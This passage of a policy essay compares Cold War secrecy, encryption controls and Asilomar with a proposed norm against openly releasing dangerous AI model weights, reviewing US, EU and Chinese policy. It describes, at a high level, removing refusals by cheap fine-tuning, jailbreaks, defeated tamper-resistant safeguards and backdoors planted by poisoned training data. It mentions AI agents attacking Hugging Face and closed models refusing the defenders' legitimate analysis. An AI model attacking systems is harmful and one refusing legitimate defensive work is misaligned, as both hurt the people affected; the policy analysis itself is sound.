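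Defenders of sharing AI answer that it is safer than sharing reactors was. India kept the plutonium from its reactor, whereas a hospital or ministry that uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, and the model's owner can refuse dangerous requests. A poor country might also benefit more from cheap, reliable access than from owning a few restricted chips.

A government that relied on a foreign supplier's AI would have to trust that its access would last. Article IV at least gave NPT members a right they could invoke, and their reactors stayed in place when relations soured. In June, every foreign user of Fable 5, including those in allied countries, lost access in one evening because of a letter they had not seen. A government that watched this has good reason to want its own chips and models unless the supplier offers a binding guarantee of access. None of the leading AI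 powers has yet offered one.

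## How Cold War governments controlled scientific publication

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' lists mostly restrict materials and machines. A country also needs to know how to use them, and from 1939 onwards scientists and governments repeatedly tried to keep that knowledge out of print. Their record is relevant to AI because papers on how to train a model and the model's weights are both information.

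In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that physical assets, such as uranium, are far easier to govern than non-physical ones, such as designs and software. He argued that rules on information are often necessary but seldom enough without something physical to control as well. Physicists' first attempt to agree to withhold papers failed, but a second attempt a year later largely succeeded, even though his argument implies that such an agreement had little chance.

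### The physicists' silence on fission

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to think about chain reactions. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could break up another atom, and the energy would grow explosively. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In January 1939 news reached New York that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and believed scientists had a duty to publish.

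In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. By mid-March, researchers at Columbia and a group under Frédéric Joliot in Paris had each found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Joliot's group published. Szilard and a few other refugees persuaded the Columbia researchers to hold back their papers, and on 31 March the refugees cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and the editor of the main American physics journal agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

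Joliot refused about a week later. He disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. As far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting the pact, and he doubted that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, he might lose his research funding. An American news service had just reported, wrongly, that a group in Washington had beaten him to his result. This was a stag hunt, a situation in which each party does best by cooperating if the others do too, but does badly by cooperating alone.

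On 22 April his group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true average is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, a British physicist warned his government, and both governments began to support research.

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld a paper of his own in February 1940, then pressed others to withhold theirs. Fermi and a student had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and found that it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed after George Pegram,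 a senior colleague, also asked. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element, now known as plutonium, that could itself sustain fission.

That June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, win support for the review committee he was setting up. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, journal editors sent papers they were unsure about to Breit, who circulated them to his committee and told the editors whether to print. The arrangement had no legal force. Breit offered authors later publication under the original date, which partly eased the fear of losing credit that had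 troubled Joliot.

The carbon figure was probably the most valuable thing they hid. German scientists later made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon in favour of heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the German authorities decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme, so a working reactor might not have led to a weapon in time.

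Another drawback of the silence was that people could notice it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. Soviet spies then obtained much more than the journals would have printed.

### Secret from birth

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary silence with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which defined "Restricted Data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing material for them, and using that material for power. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists and officials decide only whether to release it. The rule applies equally to private citizens who have never seen a government document, so in principle a physicist who worked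 out a bomb design at home could lack the clearance to keep her own notes.

Some scientists thought controlling publication was futile from the start. Soon after the war, a group of young physicists in Pennsylvania gave seminars on reactors and atomic bombs, though none of them was an expert on the subject. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* in Physics Today, they relied on prewar papers and on Smyth's history, which the government itself had released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

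For three decades publishers complied with government requests. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was the first publication to refuse the government's changes and end up in court. In February 1979 its editors sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and no access to Restricted Data. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret parts, but the editors declined and the government sued.

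On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren barred publication of the article's technical parts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he found concepts in it that he could not find in any public source, and he thought it could save a medium-sized country time. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, about 26 years after the first American one. Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but that people could repair this damage later, whereas wrongly allowing publication might help to cause a nuclear war.

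Warren never estimated how likely the article was to lead to a war, so the same comparison could justify suppressing almost anything remotely linked to a catastrophe. His point about delay was stronger. The magazine's side had argued that other countries would eventually get the hydrogen bomb, and he replied that time itself can matter a great deal.

The injunction against Howard Morland's H-bomb article lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, put much the same ideas into a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter in September, and the government gave up trying to suppress the article a day later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. Morland's article came out in November. No higher court ever decided whether the born-secret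 rule is constitutional, and the Department of Energy (2018) still administers it.

The wave of new hydrogen bombs that Warren feared did not follow. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested them, though many experts doubt India's claim, and there is no public evidence that either country learned anything from Morland. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and building one takes a large industry and many skilled people, all of which were much harder to get than the idea.

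### The reactor secrets that the United States gave away

Officials who guarded weapon designs also released a great deal of reactor science. The 1946 Act let them declassify only information whose release would not adversely affect national security. In 1954, a few months after Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, Congress passed a new Act that allowed release if it posed no "undue risk". Quist sees a larger change behind the new wording, because Congress had assumed in 1946 that help with reactors would also help with bombs, and by 1954 it trusted safeguards to prevent that.

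At a United Nations conference on peaceful uses of the atom, held in Geneva in August 1955, the American delegation startled the other delegates by handing over eight volumes of technical information. The first volume covered six types of reactor, according to the press report *Industrial Use of Atom*. Homi Bhabha, the conference president and head of India's nuclear programme, accepted the volumes. The United States, Britain and Canada agreed on another large release at the end of 1956, but officials meant to withhold details of naval reactors and reactors that made plutonium for weapons.

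That line was hard to maintain, because civilian reactors make plutonium too. American officials weighing the risks of the programme judged that any reasonably advanced industrial country could already learn from open literature how to build a plant to extract plutonium. A plant that separated about 20 kilograms a year, or two and a half "significant quantities" by the IAEA's later measure, would cost around $500,000, and the reactor to feed it would cost $10 million to $15 million. India finished its first separation plant in 1964, using a chemical process that the United States had declassified, and the plant supplied the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. Because the chemistry was already public, the exporters who then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group tried to control the plants.

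Openness also gave the United States information about foreign nuclear work. Less than three weeks after the conference opened, the Atomic Energy Commission (1955) wrote that it had gathered a large amount there, which would help the intelligence agencies. Vermeer thinks Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, but he adds that many of the most important parts of today's non-proliferation system grew out of it.

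### Leaving basic research open

By the early 1980s the US government was worried about how much Western technology with military uses the Soviet Union was obtaining, and some officials blamed universities and scientific meetings. In August 1982 the Defense Department had roughly a hundred unclassified papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego shortly before it began.

The National Academy of Sciences had already asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. Some members had held senior defence posts, and the panel received secret intelligence briefings. Its report of September 1982 confirmed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, mostly through espionage, legal purchases and illegal exports, and very little through open scientific communication. The panel thought the United States would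 gain more by staying ahead than by hiding its research.

"Scientific Communication and National Security" (1982) recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met four conditions, and few university projects would meet them all. The field had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. The technology had to have a direct military use, or involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses. The Soviet Union had to stand to gain a significant military benefit soon. Finally, the United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries that guarded the technology equally well.

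President Reagan went further in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It made openness the default for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If a federal agency thought a project was too sensitive for open publication, it had to classify the work, preferably deciding to do so before it awarded the money. Officials could no longer pressure researchers to withhold unclassified results. The directive made an exception for restrictions that Congress had written into law, so the born-secret rule and export controls remained in force.

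The policy has outlasted the Cold War, and the George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in 2001. Its benefit is hard to measure, because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have failed to learn under a stricter rule. The best evidence for the policy is that a panel with access to secret briefings looked for serious harm from open research and found little. The directive gives only limited protection to openness in AI. It lets scientists publish but does not require them to, and its definition of fundamental research does not cover companies that keep their training methods private for commercial reasons.

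### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the United States, it was almost entirely a government activity until the 1970s. Then publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that it would soon be unable to read what it intercepted.

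The NSA tried and failed to stop funding for encryption research. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional body of engineers that a planned symposium might break the arms export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began talking to universities, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of papers. Vermeer credits this consensus with the early success of the controls, but weak demand may have mattered as much, since few people outside government yet needed strong encryption. The agreement broke down once banks and online shops needed it too.

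The government controlled encryption mainly by restricting exports. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies generally needed a licence to sell it abroad, and in the early 1990s licences were easy to get only for keys of about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher using about 120 workstations broke a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days. American customers could have a version with 128-bit keys, which would have taken him about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as long to break.

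The controls covered publication too. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to put his own encryption program online, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, according to the news site SAN (2026). In 1994 the State Department required a licence to export a disk containing encryption code, though it let a textbook with the same code printed in it leave the country freely.

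Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protects code as speech. That November President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to a less restrictive list run by the Commerce Department. SAN says the ruling pushed him to act, but commercial pressure probably counted for at least as much. The National Academies had concluded that year that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. In 1999 an appeals court panel found the publishing restrictions unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government let companies export most products after a single technical review and let people post source code online if they notified officials. Bernstein had won in practice, but the case left no final precedent to settle later ones, including any about model weights.

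Vermeer thinks the controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, but determined users, who worried the NSA most, got it anyway. American companies lost sales to foreign ones. Ordinary users got weaker security, partly because engineers had built the weak export option into common standards, where it stayed after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers were still finding security holes that traced back to it, and in 2023 they found some in a radio system that police forces use.

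### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe could escape and cause cancer, and stopped their own experiments. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked laboratories everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. According to Paul Berg, who led the committee, all laboratories in universities and industry complied.

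About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials came too. They agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US government soon turned these precautions into guidelines for the research it funded.

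Biologists at Asilomar limited what people did in the laboratory and left them free to publish. Scientists also gave up much less during the pause than Szilard had asked Joliot to give up. The pause was short and covered a few kinds of experiment, and the researchers themselves would have been among the first people infected by anything that escaped. Vermeer thinks it held because a small community agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions of safety. Later disputes over editing human embryos involved ethics and many more people, and they went worse. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although Chinese regulations forbade the procedure. Other researchers had known of his plans and did not stop him.

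A 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Developers, including many who had signed the letter, ignored it. Vermeer attributes this to the lack of a similar consensus on the risks.

### Ideas, equipment and model weights

Vermeer's distinction between physical and non-physical assets explains the encryption case well. By the 1990s very many people wanted strong encryption, any competent programmer could write it from published papers, and any computer could run it, so the government had nothing scarce to control.

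The fission papers were also only information, yet withholding them helped. Only a handful of laboratories could measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, so when one group withheld its result, others had to rely on their own mistaken measurements. Knowing the result was still far from enough to build a bomb. In 1939 the American uranium committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide just to take measurements. By the time of Morland's article, secrecy no longer kept an amateur from working out much of the bomb's design, but lack of equipment still kept anyone except a government from building it.

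Published AI methods are as easy to copy as encryption was, but using them to train a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips. Morland deduced the design of the hydrogen bomb by reading and thinking, but nobody can deduce a model's weights that way. A rival has to pay for its own training run, settle for a distilled imitation, or steal the file. Secrecy should therefore protect weights better than it protects ideas while the developer holds the only copies, but hardly at all after a leak or release. Vermeer tells policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. The history of encryption supports that advice for weights that are already public, but it is a poor guide to weights that have never left the company's servers.

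## A norm against open release of dangerous models

Under the proposed norm, no developer would give the public unrestricted access to the weights of a model whose dangerous capabilities exceed an agreed level. The norm applies to the decision to publish because nobody can take back weights once they are public.

Nearly all models fall below that level and could be released as freely as they are today. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times as large as others, so treating them all alike would make little sense. The norm would restrict only the release of a model's weights. Developers could still publish their training data and code, as full open source requires, though few do. The weights matter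 most for misuse because they hold the result of the expensive training, and anyone who has them can adapt the model cheaply.

### Versions of the norm

The simplest version is a capability threshold. The developer tests a model before release and keeps the weights private if the model reaches, for example, the "High" level for biology in OpenAI's framework. Once the weights are public, an attacker can remove the safeguards and train the model further on dangerous material, so the test has to cover what the model could do after both. OpenAI ran such a test in August 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models. Its staff trained the larger model to be as harmful as they could in biology and cyberattack, and released the weights after finding that it still fell short of "High".

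Under delayed release, developers would first offer access to a model only through their own servers, where they could watch for misuse, and publish the weights later. OpenAI tried a form of delay in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, releasing it in four sizes over nine months. Before OpenAI published the largest, two computer science graduates built and published their own copy of it.

Under vetted access, a developer would give the weights to approved researchers or security firms but not to the public. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on an internet forum. Approved users could instead work with a model on the developer's machines. That would be safer, but the developer could then watch and restrict the people checking its work.

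Özcan and colleagues want a tiered scheme that matches the degree of access to the risk. The developer would bear the burden of proof, and would release a model openly only with credible evidence that its risks were manageable. If an assessment found a credible threat of misuse, the developer would restrict access or withhold the weights. When they wrote, the industry had no common standard for this, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

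### Why nobody can take a release back

Copying weights takes minutes, so many people have the file within a day of a popular release, and deleting the original doesn't remove their copies. The developer also can't see what people do with them. CNAS (2024), an American defence think tank, notes that the maker of a closed model can, at least in theory, monitor how customers use it, whereas an open model runs on anyone's hardware. When the US government objected to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch them off the same evening, which would have been impossible if the weights had been published.

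Licences don't reliably prevent the uses they prohibit. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used them for military purposes.

The safeguards inside a model are not much stronger. A chat model usually refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to refuse them late in the process. That training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can train the model a little more on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the change.

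Comparisons of how well open models resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, are less informative than they look. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, ran tests using well-known jailbreaks. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American reference models. DeepSeek had plainly taken less care, but an attacker who can retrain a published model does not need to trick it, so resistance to jailbreaks protects mainly against casual misuse.

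Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps of training meant to remove the safeguards. Later that year Qi and colleagues found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat it, and warned that tests of such defences can easily mislead.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text, and lost no measurable ability in other subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they were much smaller than the largest open models. Filtering also suits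 biology far better than cyberattack. A developer can leave out papers on pathogens, but a model that writes good software has learned most of what it needs to find flaws in it.

Nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with an open model. Özcan and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence about the models of the past few years, but those often could not help an attacker much, so we can infer little from it about models that could.

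### What a lag of four to seven months is worth

Open models trail closed ones, and estimates of the lag vary with what people measure. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In late 2025 it estimated an average of about three months on an index that combines many tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber capabilities and put the leading open models four to seven months behind (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Its figure for 2025 was six to ten months. The institute's 2026 estimate is the most useful for a norm about dangerous capabilities, though it covers only one of them.

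The companies with the most capable models already keep their weights private, so a norm that bound only them would change very little. Developers a few months behind them publish most of the open models. A norm that applied to those developers too would delay the first open release of a dangerous model until one of them published despite it.

Suppose a closed model learns to automate serious cyberattacks in January, and four other developers reach the same point after 5, 9, 14 and 20 months. If all four publish their weights, attackers have access in June. If the first holds back, attackers wait until October. If the first two hold back, attackers wait until the following March, nine months later than if all four had published. But if the first publishes, attackers get access in June even if the other three hold back. The norm's benefit therefore depends on how soon the fastest developer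 outside it reaches the capability, and recruiting most of the industry may achieve little if one fast developer stays out.

Whether nine months is a lot depends on how long defenders need. If they need a year to repair the software that such a model can attack, a lag of four to seven months leaves them exposed for five to eight months. A norm that added six months to the lag would cut the exposure to two months at most. Early access for defenders has the same effect as delay for attackers, so Anthropic gave defenders more time, even without a norm, by providing Mythos 5 first to organisations that could fix their own software.

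Delaying release helps less in biology. Stronger screening of DNA orders and better disease surveillance may take years, and a software update can't make a recipe for a pathogen obsolete. A few months of delay would help only governments that had already begun to prepare. But filtering works best in this field, so a developer might publish a capable general model without the dangerous biology.

Closed developers partly control the lag. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot built its open model Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, closed companies could lengthen the lag by guarding their outputs better. Even so, the norm would not deny access permanently. Students who were not unusually gifted or rich copied GPT-2 within a few months.

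### The case for openness

The commercial argument for open models is about price and choice. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies published a letter urging the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argued that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model (Microsoft 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that OpenAI and Google, missing from the original list, added their names within a day, and that a later version had 77 signatories. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Two days before that letter was published, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had sent their own. They cited a survey in which nearly half the founders used open models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

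Open models save customers money. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to a November 2026 report by two House committees, which Uren (2026) describes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. Anyone with servers can offer an open model to customers, so hosts compete until the price falls close to the cost of computing.

The signatories have their own interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, just as Anthropic and OpenAI earn more when customers can't run a rival's model themselves. These interests are a reason to discount both sides' rhetoric, but they aren't evidence for either position.

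Openness also lets outsiders study a model closely, and much of the research on safeguards described above depended on it. Open models can help defenders too, most clearly in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's engineers tried to use leading closed models to analyse the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The engineers finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that they ran on their own servers. A norm that kept such models from everyone would have hurt Hugging Face more than the agents attacking it.

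Vetted access could answer part of this. A company under attack won't wait a week for approval, but a security firm could get approved in advance. Inspecting the weights also reveals less than inspecting ordinary source code. Researchers at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute showed that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant a hidden "backdoor", which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Finding a backdoor in a finished model is very hard. The Manhattan Institute notes that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in any Chinese model.

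Governments outside the United States and China care most about independence. A user who sends work to a closed model leaves records on someone else's machines. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* uses the case to argue for models that customers run themselves. Customers can also lose access to a closed model suddenly, as foreign customers of Fable 5 did in one evening in June. An index of government-backed AI projects, described in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, lists 40 national language models whose builders disclose their method. Of these, 23 use someone else's open weights at least in part.

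The replies to this argument are weaker than the replies about scrutiny. In *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, the Centre for Future Generations warns Europeans that uncritical use of Chinese open models would replace one dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the spread of these free models to the Chinese firm Huawei's spread of telecoms equipment, and expects China to profit from the services around them. Both have a point about future versions, but a government that has downloaded a model keeps it whatever the supplier does next, which no closed supplier offers.

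Reliance on China is also the main American argument for openness. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, 60 per cent of American requests in August went to open models, most of them Chinese. These users take on some risk. In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned topics such as Tibet. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open models the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI.

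The norm would still let American companies publish anything below the danger level. The Manhattan Institute thinks some models could be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and still safe enough to publish, but admits that the room for them is narrow. There would be none if Chinese developers published models above the danger level, because American models below it would be weaker. If the norm bound only American firms, they would lose customers and influence while anyone could still download dangerous weights. This seems a decisive objection to a norm for American firms alone, but a much weaker one to a norm that Chinese developers also kept.

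### Are weights speech?

A voluntary norm against publishing model weights doesn't require a law. An American law against publishing them would probably be challenged in court, and the encryption cases of the 1990s left no final precedent to settle the question.

Model weights look less like speech than Daniel Bernstein's encryption program did. Programmers write source code, and other programmers can read it to learn an idea. Nobody writes weights line by line or can learn what someone thinks by reading a trillion numbers. But researchers do study published weights to learn how models work, so a court might well treat publishing them as partly expressive.

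A court could treat model weights as speech and still uphold a restriction on releasing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order forbidding a magazine's publisher to post it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than anything it expressed. The government could similarly defend a rule about models that help make pathogens. It would have to show that the rule served an important interest and restricted no more speech than necessary, which would be easier for a narrow capability threshold than for a broad ban.

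The timing of a restriction is a harder problem. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop people from publishing, and generally prefer to punish unlawful speech afterwards. But released weights cannot be recalled, so punishment after release comes too late to prevent the danger. This pushes lawmakers towards prior restraints, the kind of rule that is hardest to defend, as the government found when it tried to stop the H-bomb article in 1979.

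A ban on Chinese models would raise a different problem. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a Cold War law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Critics of DeepSeek's models complain that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models in CAISI's tests. A ban on that ground would look uncomfortably like the 1965 law. A ban based on measured danger, whatever the model's nationality, would stand a better chance of surviving in court.

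### American policy

On 4 August 2026 the White House told leading AI companies how it would carry out the voluntary pre-release review that President Trump had ordered in June. The review would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the exemption covered models made by US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Citing American media, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency, reported that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities would go to government testers, although an exempt open model might face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

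This is close to the reverse of the proposed norm. The government checks closed models, which their makers can withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. One defence is that American open models are well behind the frontier, so testers should spend their time on closed ones. That holds only while open models stay behind, and a review triggered by a jump in ability is of little use if testers discover the jump after the model is published.

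The policy had not changed by late November, when a White House official told Reuters that the administration had always strongly supported open models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Trump and Vice-President Vance had just pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as chief executive, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models. Amodei had publicly disagreed with parts of Huang's position, arguing that a sufficiently capable model could help people turn publicly available material into biological weapons.

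Washington's doubts are about Chinese models instead. The administration is considering whether to make American companies disclose when they use them. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees asked it to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models and to give American open developers more computing power. Uren finds the committees' report vague about the security risks. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill Congress had already advanced on 1 September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of foreign ones, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026).

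The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may change some of this in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to add audit and disclosure duties to the FRONTIER Act, a pending bill on frontier AI. On 3 December, signatories of the White House's voluntary AI accord, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern auditors, board committees and internal controls, so an open developer could meet them all and still publish a dangerous model.

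The autumn's proposals mostly try to shape open release rather than stop it. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading laboratories the exemption from competition law that they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would release capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. This would add the step that the White House left out, but it would bind only the laboratories that accepted the deal, and a fixed schedule might pressure the evaluators to approve models.

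Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. American export law makes this harder because it generally does not cover published information. Even the January 2025 rule on model weights, since abandoned, exempted published weights, so a company could avoid the control by publishing them.

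### Europe, Meta and Mistral

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating open models. Its AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce severe risks whether or not they publish the weights. The voluntary code of practice of July 2025 explains how. Because nobody can monitor a published model, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. Developers still make the first judgement about whether their own models are safe enough.

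Mistral, a French company known for its open models, committed to the code, but Meta refused to sign it. In mid-2025 neither had done much in practice. Mistral offered a tool for screening users' inputs but had not published fuller tests of dangerous capabilities. Meta had a safety framework but released its most advanced models that year without publishing an assessment of them against it. Meta's 2026 open model, Muse Glimmer, is small enough to run on a personal device, which probably makes it less dangerous than a large one.

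### China's draft export rules

Chinese developers publish more capable models than anyone else, usually every few months. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba soon promised to open a model with 2.4 trillion. President Xi praised open-source AI in Shanghai that month without attaching conditions, but other parts of his government were more cautious. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the planning ministry tied open sharing to compliance systems, and the national standards body began drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

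On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries went further and proposed export controls on advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights of a model that reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, two trillion parameters, or the world's top ten on any of several measures. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. Four had passed the parameter threshold. The top-ten threshold is so loose that officials could apply it to almost any successful model.

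A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the export controls would prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state actors. This is almost the same argument as the one for a norm against open release. But the draft does not cover technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to rush to release large models before the rules take effect. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November.

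For now, China has proposed a procedure for controlling model releases but promised to allow the ones the norm would stop. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for openness. The draft might equally be a way to protect Chinese companies' secrets. Either way, it would let the government hold back a particular model, and the United States has no such procedure for open models.

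### Whether rivals could keep the norm

Agreeing on where to draw the line would be harder than agreeing on why to have one. As with non-proliferation, the number of training operations is a poor measure of danger, and someone other than the seller has to judge any test of capability. A limit on parameters, such as two trillion, is no better, because a developer can design a model to fall just below it. Developers will also argue, often truthfully, that a new model adds little to what anyone can already download. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, open models can eventually pass any level of danger without a single release that anyone would have refused.

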